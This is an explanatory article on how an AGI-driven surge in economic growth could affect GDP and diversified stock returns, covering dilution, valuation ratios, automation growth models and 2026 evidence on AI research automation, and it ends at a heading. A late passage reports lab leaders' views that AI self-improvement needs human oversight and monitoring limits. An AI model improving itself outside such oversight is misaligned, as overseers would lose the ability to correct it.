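# How an AGI-Driven Productivity Surge Would Affect GDP and Broad Stock Market Returns

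## What links GDP growth to the return on a broad stock portfolio?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services that an economy produces in a year. A broad stock portfolio is a claim on the profits of companies that produce part of that output. GDP and the value of the portfolio tend to grow together over very long periods, but they can diverge widely over a decade or even a generation. So if artificial general intelligence (AGI) made output grow several times faster than it does now, a saver's index fund might gain even more than the economy, or it might hardly gain at all.

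### AGI, output and who receives it

AGI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Economists more often write about transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the economy rather than by its capabilities. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from two regularities of industrial economies: output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate, and workers have received a fairly steady share of output. AI is transformative if it breaks one or both. A system could count as AGI and still not be transformative, for instance if firms were slow to adopt it or could not get the electricity to run it.

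Real GDP is output adjusted for price changes. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that US GDP grew 6.2 percent in current dollars and 4.3 percent in real terms from July to September. Both are annual rates, which show how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Real growth in the quarter itself was about 1 percent. These rates vary widely between quarters. In the series charted in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), the rate was 0.1 percent at the start of 2025, 4 percent one quarter later and 0.2 percent by the end of that year. Brown attributes part of the latest upward revision to the AI buildout, which is spending on AI and not yet output made with it. One strong quarter is therefore poor evidence that AI has changed the trend.

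Productivity is real output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) counts the hours of all workers, including proprietors and unpaid family members. The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, and the capital share is the percentage that owners of capital receive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour share at 60 percent today. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, the share falls to 45 percent by 2030. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

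Stock investors receive only part of the other 40 percent, because the capital share also includes rent, interest and the earnings of private businesses. *Economic Growth and Equity Investing* (Cornell, 2010) shows that after-tax corporate profits varied between 3 and 11 percent of US GDP from 1947 to 2008. Those profits are for all US corporations, including those whose shares the public cannot buy.

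A diversified portfolio here means all listed shares, held in proportion to their market value, as in a total-market index fund. Its real return is what an investor gains in a year from price changes and payouts, after inflation.

### Growth rates and levels

Small differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in output. Output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where g is the yearly growth rate.

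| Real growth a year | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The first row shows roughly the recent growth rate of rich economies. Double-digit growth here means 10 to 30 percent a year, and explosive growth means 30 percent or more.

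Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend working through such a table backwards, first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Someone who thinks a doubling sounds like a lot is in effect predicting 4.7 percent annual growth, in line with the 4 to 5 percent that they find a more reasonable baseline than double digits. A rate of 16.6 percent would make the economy ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They add that growth would not jump overnight, so later years would have to be faster still to reach the same level.

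Losses compound too. If an investor's share of a business shrinks by 2 percent a year, it will be 18 percent smaller after a decade and about half its original size after 35 years.

### The four factors

The value of a shareholder's stake is the product of four numbers:

**Stake = GDP × (listed firms' profits ÷ GDP) × (value of listed firms ÷ their profits) × (fraction of those firms the holder owns)**

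The second factor is the profit share, and the third is the price-earnings ratio, the number of years' profits that investors pay for a share. GDP and profits cancel, which leaves the value of all listed firms times the fraction owned, so the equation holds by definition in every economy. Anyone who expects shares to grow faster than the economy therefore has to say which of the other factors will rise. For modest changes, the growth rates of the four factors add up.

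Arnold Kling put that challenge to readers of Econlib (2011), an economics site. Share prices can rise faster than GDP for a long time, Kling wrote, if the price-earnings ratio climbs from about 5 to about 25, and something like that happened in the 20th century. They can also do so if shareholder-owned companies start with a small share of GDP and take a growing one. Anyone who expects either to happen again needs a story about why. Kling considered one such story, that US firms would earn more of their profits abroad, and thought the effect too small. (It is also a reason to match the two ends of the equation: a global portfolio belongs with world GDP.)

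Textbooks state the same point as a rule. Li (2024), in *CFA® Exam Tips*, notes that neither the profit share nor the price-earnings ratio can rise or fall for ever, so the trend in GDP sets the trend in the total value of shares. CFA Institute's *Capital Market Expectations, Part I* (2026), written for trainee investment analysts, limits the rule to "the very long run". This restriction matters because a profit share that starts near 10 percent could quadruple and still be well below its ceiling of 100 percent of GDP. The rule also assumes a stable division of income between workers and owners, which is one of the two regularities that transformative AI would, by definition, be liable to break. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could replace labour throughout production, the labour share would fall towards zero. A 2011 Econlib post allowed for a similar exception. It treated GDP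 growth as the limit on the growth of share prices, and expected about 3 percent unless the "Singularity" arrived.

Economic output and share values can grow at very different rates for decades, even without AGI. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2019) compares two periods in the United States. From 1966 to 1988, the real output of the corporate sector grew by 3.8 percent a year, while the real value of its shares grew by only 1.8 percent. From 1989 to 2017, output growth slowed to 2.6 percent a year, while share values rose by 7.2 percent. The paper estimates that 40 percent of the later rise came from a shift of income to shareholders, mostly at the expense of workers, and only about 25 percent from economic growth. The rest came from lower interest rates and a lower price of risk, both of which make investors pay more for the same profits. This breakdown depends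 on a statistical model, but the growth rates in the two periods come from the raw data.

Profit growth and output growth can also move in opposite directions over a few months. US growth nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the quarterly increase in corporate profits fell from $384 billion to $206 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

### Dilution and payouts

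Greenwald and colleagues measure the total value of all corporate shares. An individual investor doesn't earn the full growth in that value, because the fraction of the total they own, which is the fourth factor, tends to fall. This dilution happens when companies issue new shares to raise money or pay staff, and when new companies join the market. Someone who held every listed share in proportion last year does not own the new companies, and must add savings or sell some existing holdings to buy them.

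Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, measure dilution by comparing the growth of the market's total value with that of its price index. If total value rises tenfold while the index rises fivefold, the number of shares has in effect doubled. Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, total US market value grew 5.49 times as much as the index, which implies dilution of 2.3 percent a year. They suspect that a technological revolution would increase dilution, since new firms would need capital and old plant would go out of date faster.

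Dilution is not always a loss, though. When a private company lists its shares at a fair price, the total profits of listed firms rise and an existing holder's fraction of them falls, and on that day the two changes cancel. But the holder has missed the company's growth before the listing.

Shareholders receive payouts on top of the growth in their stake. If the four factors together grow by 3 percent a year and firms pay dividends worth 2 percent of the share price, the real return is about 5 percent. That return can stay above the growth of the economy indefinitely, as Crossing Wall Street argues in *Yes, Arnold, Stock Returns Can Outpace Economic Growth Indefinitely*, a reply to Kling. Investors as a group spend their dividends, so shareholders do not end up owning everything, as *The stock market should grow faster than GDP in the long run* points out. One investor can reinvest dividends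 and own a growing fraction of the market, but only by buying shares from somebody else. A holder who does not sell into a share buyback ends up with a larger fraction of the company, so also counting the buyback as a payout would count the same money twice.

### A decade in which GDP doubles

Take an economy that doubles in ten years, which requires growth of 7.2 percent a year, and leave payouts aside for the moment.

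| What else happens | Calculation | Stake after ten years | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.0 times | 7.2% |
| Price-earnings ratio falls from 25 to 15; dilution of 2% a year | 2 × 0.6 × 0.82 | 0.98 times | −0.2% |
| Profit share doubles | 2 × 2 | 4.0 times | 14.9% |
| All of these changes together | 2 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.82 | 1.96 times | 7.0% |

In the second row, the economy has its best decade in living memory, but shareholders earn only their dividends. Neither assumption behind that result is extreme. A price-earnings ratio of 15 is not at crash levels by historical standards, and 2 percent dilution is slightly less than Bernstein and Arnott measured. The last row is equally discouraging, because the profit share has to double just for shareholders' stake to keep up with GDP.

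The factors also affect one another, which a table of separate changes doesn't show. Faster expected growth may raise the price-earnings ratio because future profits look larger, or lower it because interest rates rise. If investors saw the boom coming, prices could jump years before output did. People who already held shares would collect the gain, while those who bought after the jump would earn an ordinary return, even during the boom.

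### Three ways it could turn out

The share of income that listed firms earn as profit determines whether the portfolio gains as much as the economy or more. GDP growth accounts for the first doubling in the example, but if investors pay less for each dollar of profit and companies keep issuing new shares, only a larger profit share can offset these effects. Whether AGI would raise that share depends on whether listed companies keep its benefits as profit or the benefits go to customers, workers and private firms.

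The portfolio might instead be roughly unaffected. In this case the price-earnings ratio matters most, and dilution adds to its effect. Prices may already reflect the growth, or investors may discount future profits at about the rate those profits grow. *Economic growth and equity returns* (2005) takes this view of ordinary growth. It argues that whether China grew by 3 or 7 percent a year was largely irrelevant to future returns on Chinese stocks, although a shrinking economy would probably hurt them. Both rates are far below explosive growth, so applying the argument to AGI requires caution.

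In the remaining case, the portfolio grows but becomes a smaller part of the world's wealth. This depends on ownership in a wider sense than the fourth factor alone. An investor's share of world wealth equals the fraction of listed firms they own times those firms' share of all wealth. Dilution reduces the fraction they own. The listed firms' share falls if the most valuable AI businesses stay private, or if the gains go to owners of land or other assets outside the stock market. If world wealth quadruples in a decade while the portfolio doubles, the investor earns 7.2 percent a year before payouts, which is excellent by past standards, but their share of world wealth halves.

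*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a harsher version. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents produced the rest.) Ordinary households in the model can buy listed AI stocks but not founders' stakes, shares in firms not yet listed, or claims on firms that do not yet exist. Chen assumes, rather than estimates, that the sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent and halves the households' share of it, leaving them consuming 25 percent less than before. If their share fell by only a fifth, they would consume 20 percent more than before but would still fall further behind the owners of AI.

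An investor can keep pace with GDP and still fall behind the owners of AI, because GDP measures income and the owners' fortunes are wealth. This would happen if private AI fortunes grew faster than GDP while the investor's portfolio only matched it.

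## How could AGI make GDP grow by 10 percent a year or more?

The standard theory of economic growth allows growth of 10 percent a year or more. In the theory, rich economies grow slowly because production needs people, and the number of people hardly rises. AGI, combined with machines that can do physical work, would remove that limit. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines could produce more machines, and on whether AI also sped up the research that improves them.

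### Why growth is slow now

The Solow model, the usual starting point in courses on growth, has one equation for output and one for capital:

**Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)**

**yearly change in K = sY − dK**

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is capital's share of income, about one third. People save and invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year.

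Suppose capital quadruples while labour and technology stay the same. Output rises by only 59 percent, because each worker now has four machines to run instead of one, but the amount of capital that wears out also quadruples. Since investment is a constant fraction of output, it eventually only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. Saving more raises growth only temporarily. Doubling the saving rate eventually makes the economy 41 percent richer, after which growth returns to its old rate.

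Lasting growth therefore has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put this growth at about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. Much of that technology was automation, yet growth stayed steady. They explain this with a model in which output requires many tasks and no task can easily replace another. When machines take over a task, workers move to the tasks that remain, and an extra hour of labour there adds more to total output. If the elasticity of substitution across tasks is one half, for example, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year has the same effect as making workers 2 percent more productive every year. Growth stays moderate because the tasks that still need people limit total output.

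### When machines can do every task

Once machines can do everything, labour no longer limits output, and doubling the machines doubles production. The two equations become very simple:

**Y = AK**

**growth rate = sA − d**

A now means the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. Since machines also build the machines, Trammell and Korinek interpret it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With depreciation at 5 percent, the formula gives these growth rates:

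| Output per unit of capital (A) | Saving rate (s) | sA − d | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 8.3% − 5% | 3.3% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 16.7% − 5% | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 15% − 5% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% − 5% | 20% |
| 1.4 | 25% | 35% − 5% | 30% |

In the first row, the capital stock is worth three years' output, roughly the ratio in rich economies today. Even with machines doing all the work, the economy grows more slowly than the United States did, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2026. Full automation makes very fast growth possible, but it doesn't determine how fast the economy grows.

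Automation could raise or lower the saving rate. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on capital income currently save more than people who live on wages, so automation could raise saving by shifting income to capital owners. But if impatient retirees hold most of the capital, automation could lower saving.

A lot depends on what the machines cost. If a robot that replaces a worker is very expensive, an economy of such robots will reproduce itself slowly, and firms will keep hiring people as long as they are cheaper. But Trammell and Korinek show that if wages keep rising while the price of a robot stays the same, firms will eventually find it profitable to build even expensive robots. On their account, full automation will probably arrive at some point even without a sudden leap in AI, provided that machines able to do all work can be built at some price.

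Growth accelerates if A keeps rising, because output then grows at A's growth rate plus sA − d. In the first row of the table, A is one third and the saving rate is 25 percent. If A improves by 2 percent a year from there, growth begins at 5.3 percent, passes 10 percent after about 22 years and reaches 30 percent after almost 70. If A improves by 10 percent a year, growth begins at 13.3 percent and reaches 30 percent in about 11 years. Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

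Land and raw materials would still limit growth, since machines cannot make more land, but the limit could be high. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek calculate what happens if that share stays at 5 percent. Instead of accelerating without end, growth settles at the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can accumulate. Today the main such input is labour, which receives about two thirds of income, so technology growing at 1 percent a year supports output growth of 1.5 percent. With labour automated and only land fixed, the divisor drops to 0.05, and the same 1 percent supports output growth of 20 percent. But if resources proved hard to replace, their share of income would climb as machines multiplied, and growth would eventually slow.

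### When AI does the research

Improvement in technology comes from research, which AI could also automate. Economists describe research with an idea production function:

**growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ**

Here A is again the general level of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. It is usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more people.

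The ratio λ/β matters most. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about one third for the whole economy, from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, research effort has to grow by 3 percent a year to keep technology growing by 1 percent. Once technology has doubled, the economy needs eight times the original research effort to maintain that growth rate.

Now suppose computers can do research but production still needs people. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more computers, and the computers do more research. A 1 percent improvement in technology therefore leads to about 1 percent more research effort, which raises technology's growth rate by λ percent, but ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by β percent. The feedback sustains itself only if λ is at least β. If λ is one third of β, the feedback fades, and long-run technology growth rises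 only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

Even so, the economy could grow rapidly for a time first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

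The ratio also varies greatly between fields. Trammell and Korinek infer a value of about 5 for semiconductors, because chip efficiency has grown five times as fast as the research workforce behind it. They put the ratio above 1 for AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the software evidence to argue that AI systems that can fully automate AI development might create dramatically better systems within months, even without more computing power.

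These calculations leave out other things that research needs. Chip designers have benefited from advances in materials and machinery, so the semiconductor workforce may not account for all of the progress in chips. Trammell and Korinek also point out that AI may need data from real economic activity, such as what people learn on the job, and an economy produces such data only as fast as it grows. Competition could also slow research. A company that invents something earns high profits only until a rival improves on it, and if improvements came fast enough, the expected profits would no longer pay for the research.

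Automating both research and production makes acceleration much easier to reach. If capital does a share α of production and all of the research, growth speeds up when

**λ ÷ (1 − α) > β**

With λ/β at one third, this requires α to exceed two thirds, about twice capital's share in the standard model. Full automation of production easily meets this condition because it raises α to one, or close to one if land still matters. Trammell and Korinek, in a survey published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, therefore conclude that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone may not. Automating research could still speed up the development of machines that automate production.

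### How little automation might be enough

Real economies will automate some tasks in every sector before they automate all tasks in any one sector. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model this case as a network of research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. For instance, better chips make AI research more productive, and better AI helps to design chips. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further and creates a second feedback loop. They call growth "explosive" if its rate keeps rising, even if the rate is still far below 30 percent a year.

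Their condition compares the combined strength of the two loops with the drag from diminishing returns. It depends only on today's labour share, the returns to research in each technology sector and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their summary for general readers, reports that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough to meet the condition. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards meeting it as automating a task in final goods production, because returns to hardware research have diminished so slowly.

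Growth rises more than proportionally with the share of tasks automated. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another 5 percentage points makes growth accelerate without limit. This happens because each gain in output leads to further gains through the feedback loops. If every extra dollar of output leads to another 50 cents, the total gain is two dollars. At 90 cents, the total is ten dollars, and at a full dollar, the total has no limit.

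The 13 percent threshold is surprisingly low, and it rests on a strong assumption. In the model, the economy can make up for slow tasks by doing more of the fast ones, just easily enough that each task's share of total spending stays constant. Automating 13 percent of labour's tasks would then cut a labour share of 60 percent to about 52 percent. If scarce human tasks instead took a growing share of spending, each additional AI worker would add less to output than the one before. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

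Crossing the threshold does not mean that growth takes off soon. Davidson and colleagues note that close to it, many decades may pass before output "diverges to infinity". A simpler equation than theirs makes the reason clear. Let technology grow at a rate g today, and let that rate rise by ε percent for every 1 percent that technology improves. The equation reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (ε × g) years. If g is 3 percent and ε is 1, that takes 33 years. If ε is 0.1, the feedback is still self-sustaining but the wait is 333 years, and if ε is 5 it is less than seven. (No real economy can become infinite. The date only marks where the model stops being usable.)

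The data provide much less information about ε than about the threshold. Whether growth accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, which Bloom and colleagues estimate. How soon it accelerates depends on the sizes of λ and β, and Trammell and Korinek note that the same estimates don't show whether both are large or both are small.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a much faster case, with parameters chosen to fit recent trends in AI. Full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, the point at which the equations reach infinity, within six years. They describe the calculation as a back-of-the-envelope illustration, and it leaves out bottlenecks altogether. It is better evidence that software research could matter enormously than that the economy will in fact grow this way. It is also not independent of the survey by Trammell and Korinek,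 because Korinek is an author of both. (He has since joined the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, but did this research at the University of Virginia.)

### A model that starts from computer chips

Most growth models take automation as given. *GATE* (Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, is an attempt to derive it from spending on chips and software.

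The calculation begins with effective compute, the number of computer operations performed, adjusted for better algorithms. An Nvidia H100 chip cost about $30,000 and performed about 10^15 operations a second, so each dollar spent on one bought roughly 10^18 operations a year. Research then makes both chips and software more efficient, which is modeled with equations of the same form as the idea production function. Better software improves every chip already in use, while benefiting from a better chip design requires buying new chips.

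Effective compute determines how much work AI can do. Larger training runs increase the range of tasks that AI can perform, and the computing power available to run the trained systems determines how many "digital workers" perform them. Developers can partly substitute one for the other. In one example, using 100 times as much computing power to run a model has the same effect as a training run ten times as large. Automating tasks raises output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in more chips and research, which starts the cycle again.

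GATE also includes several limits on growth. The cost of building chip factories and data centres rises steeply when investors build them quickly, chips wear out fast, and efficiency has physical limits. Users can also make tasks harder to substitute for one another or add a fixed input such as land. They choose the parameter values, so the model produces a range of scenarios rather than a single forecast. According to Trammell and Korinek, GATE's calibrated results suggest that AI could do nearly all research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth, though they note that parts of the calibration are speculative.

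Several assumptions push GATE towards fast growth. A single benevolent planner decides how much to invest, and in the basic version the planner knows exactly what the investment will achieve. Real companies do not know this, and they cannot capture all the benefits of their research, so they would probably invest less. Optional settings account for both problems. The model also leaves out shortages of training data. However, it leaves out all productivity growth that does not come from AI too, which lowers its growth estimates. GATE has no competing firms because a planner runs the whole economy, so investors cannot use it to estimate how much of the growth would become profit.

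### Who expects such growth

Many of the people who predict double-digit growth build AI. Moll and Imas, who disagree, collected several of these predictions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay "Situational Awareness" that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 percent a year.

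These growth rates would require very different levels of capital productivity. With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, the AK formula gives 10 percent growth if capital produces 60 percent of its own value each year. For 100 percent growth, capital would have to produce more than four times its own value each year. Machines would have to be about twice as productive as the first row of the table assumes to meet a forecast of 12 percent growth, and about thirteen times as productive to meet a forecast of yearly doubling.

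The forecasts nevertheless rest on much the same reasoning. Digital workers are cheap to copy, so labour stops being scarce. Companies reinvest the extra output in more chips and robots, and AI researchers improve both. Moll and Imas accept that this works in theory, and say they can produce a growth explosion in a slightly extended Solow model with "seemingly innocuous" numbers. But they doubt that every necessary condition will hold within the next 10 to 15 years.

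80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes slower feedback loops that could transform the economy over five to 20 years, even without superintelligence, so fast growth does not depend on AI improving itself within months. This is a more cautious argument than one based on a sudden leap in software, but it still requires AI that can replace workers across most of the economy and investors willing to pay for an enormous number of machines.

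### How far AI research has been automated by late 2026

Economic statistics are little help in judging these forecasts. Trammell and Korinek find no sign so far that machines have become good general substitutes for labour, but a takeoff that began inside AI laboratories would show up in GDP only late, so its absence from the figures is weak evidence against it. The laboratories' own measurements are a more direct guide.

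Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, published one such measurement in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that AI systems get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

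Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI has also reported progress on research work itself. According to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the company's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March and 46 percent in October. Its coding agent, Codex, also contributed ideas for pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made with AI's help,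 could come as early as 2027. Even the October success rate is well short of the full automation of software research in Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation.

The sudden fall in loss may have a more ordinary cause. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research and a large amount of unused computing power all at once. On this view, the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and the steep part will not last. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it.

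Other measures of AI capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, describes a METR note on this mismatch. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would affect the broader capability indexes but not the loss. Loss also does not capture progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning.

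Anthropic's models are also improving faster, at 1.9 times the historical rate according to a METR estimate reported by Huxiu. Some observers credit AI agents that help with the research. nostalgebraist (2024) offered a different explanation in late 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running comment thread. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and agents were not yet good enough to be the cause. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because the same technique began producing gains there a year later. If so, each company has sped up once, and neither speedup came from AI doing the research.

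It would be evidence of self-sustaining feedback if progress kept accelerating while human staff and spending on computers grew no faster than before. Faster progress alone would not be enough, even if all these measures agreed, because the idea production function relates progress to research effort and a loss curve records only the progress. If OpenAI's computing power and research staff also grew much faster in 2026, its loss curve could steepen while λ/β remained below one.

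The laboratories might also choose to automate research more slowly than they could, whereas growth models usually assume that a company will do so as soon as it can. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

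## What could keep growth lower, and what do forecasters expect?

In the standard models, growth becomes explosive only if machines take over nearly all work or the economy can easily manage without the work they cannot do. Otherwise, the tasks that remain slow or scarce, which economists call weak links, limit total output, however cheap the other tasks become.

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's essay, asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing was about to become would have predicted that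 the US economy would keep growing at 2 percent.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) suggested that growth may depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well.

### How much free tasks would add to output

The strength of weak links depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily the output of one task replaces the output of another. When it equals 0.5, the usual production function takes a simple form:

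**1 ÷ Y = a₁ ÷ Y₁ + a₂ ÷ Y₂ + …**

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done, and a₁ and a₂ are fixed weights. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. If tasks with a combined cost share s become free and unlimited, their terms drop to zero, the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, and output rises to 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its former level.

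Similarly, if commuters spend half their travel time on a train and half walking, even an instantaneous train could only cut their travel time in half.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. Free and unlimited software would multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.98, a gain of about 2 percent, or roughly one ordinary year's growth. If tasks that make up half of all costs became free, output would double, but only once. If that change took ten years, the economy would grow by an extra 7.2 percent a year for the decade, and growth would then return to its old rate unless machines took over more tasks.

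For other values of the elasticity σ, output rises to (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) times its former level:

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The second row roughly describes cognitive work, if that work earns half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP. Depending on the elasticity, unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy anywhere from 20 percent larger to more than three times its current size. As the elasticity approaches one, the gain grows without limit, even if only one task becomes free.

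All of these figures hold other inputs fixed, including the number of people who do the remaining tasks. If all the workers and machines released from the free tasks could do the remaining ones equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). At the lowest elasticity in the table, free cognitive work would then add about 80 percent to output instead of 20 percent. In practice, programmers and accountants would have to become electricians and nurses, so the gain would probably fall between these two figures and take years to arrive.

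The best evidence that the elasticity is below one comes from spending on computers. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, it would make up a growing share of firms' costs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the share of US business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and argue that the elasticity across tasks must be lower than those studies find, because the studies also capture firms' ability to automate more tasks. But the question is not settled. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 for the Anthropic Institute's model and note that some estimates exceed one.

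### What past automation did for growth

Jones and Tonetti use this framework to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. Their data cover US private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture over nearly the same period, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine's cost falls to that of a worker. Because the two cost the same at that point, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

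There are no official statistics on how many tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one by a given year. They call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, with firms automating about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

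Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 1.2 percent a year over the period. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, that growth would have been 87 percent lower, even with the same improvement in machines, because the weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

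These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and plan to repeat the exercise many times.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation makes research more productive, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run the model once with machines improving as fast as they did across the whole private business sector, and once with machines everywhere improving as fast as they did in the computer industry.

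In the slower simulation, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. Yet the same equations imply that growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year. The long-run rate is Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ), where Φ is the strength of the feedback, estimated at 0.95, and n is population growth of 1 percent. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9 percent. Φ cannot be estimated that precisely from the historical data, so the result of slow growth over the next few decades is more reliable than the eventual rate.

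In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth in the faster simulation reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Slides for a May talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give updated figures of about 7 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040 (Jones 2026). In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

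In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether AI eventually takes over every task or humans keep 3 percent of them forever. For a saver looking 20 years ahead, the speed at which AI takes over tasks therefore matters far more than whether it will ever do all of them.

### Will the weak links last that long?

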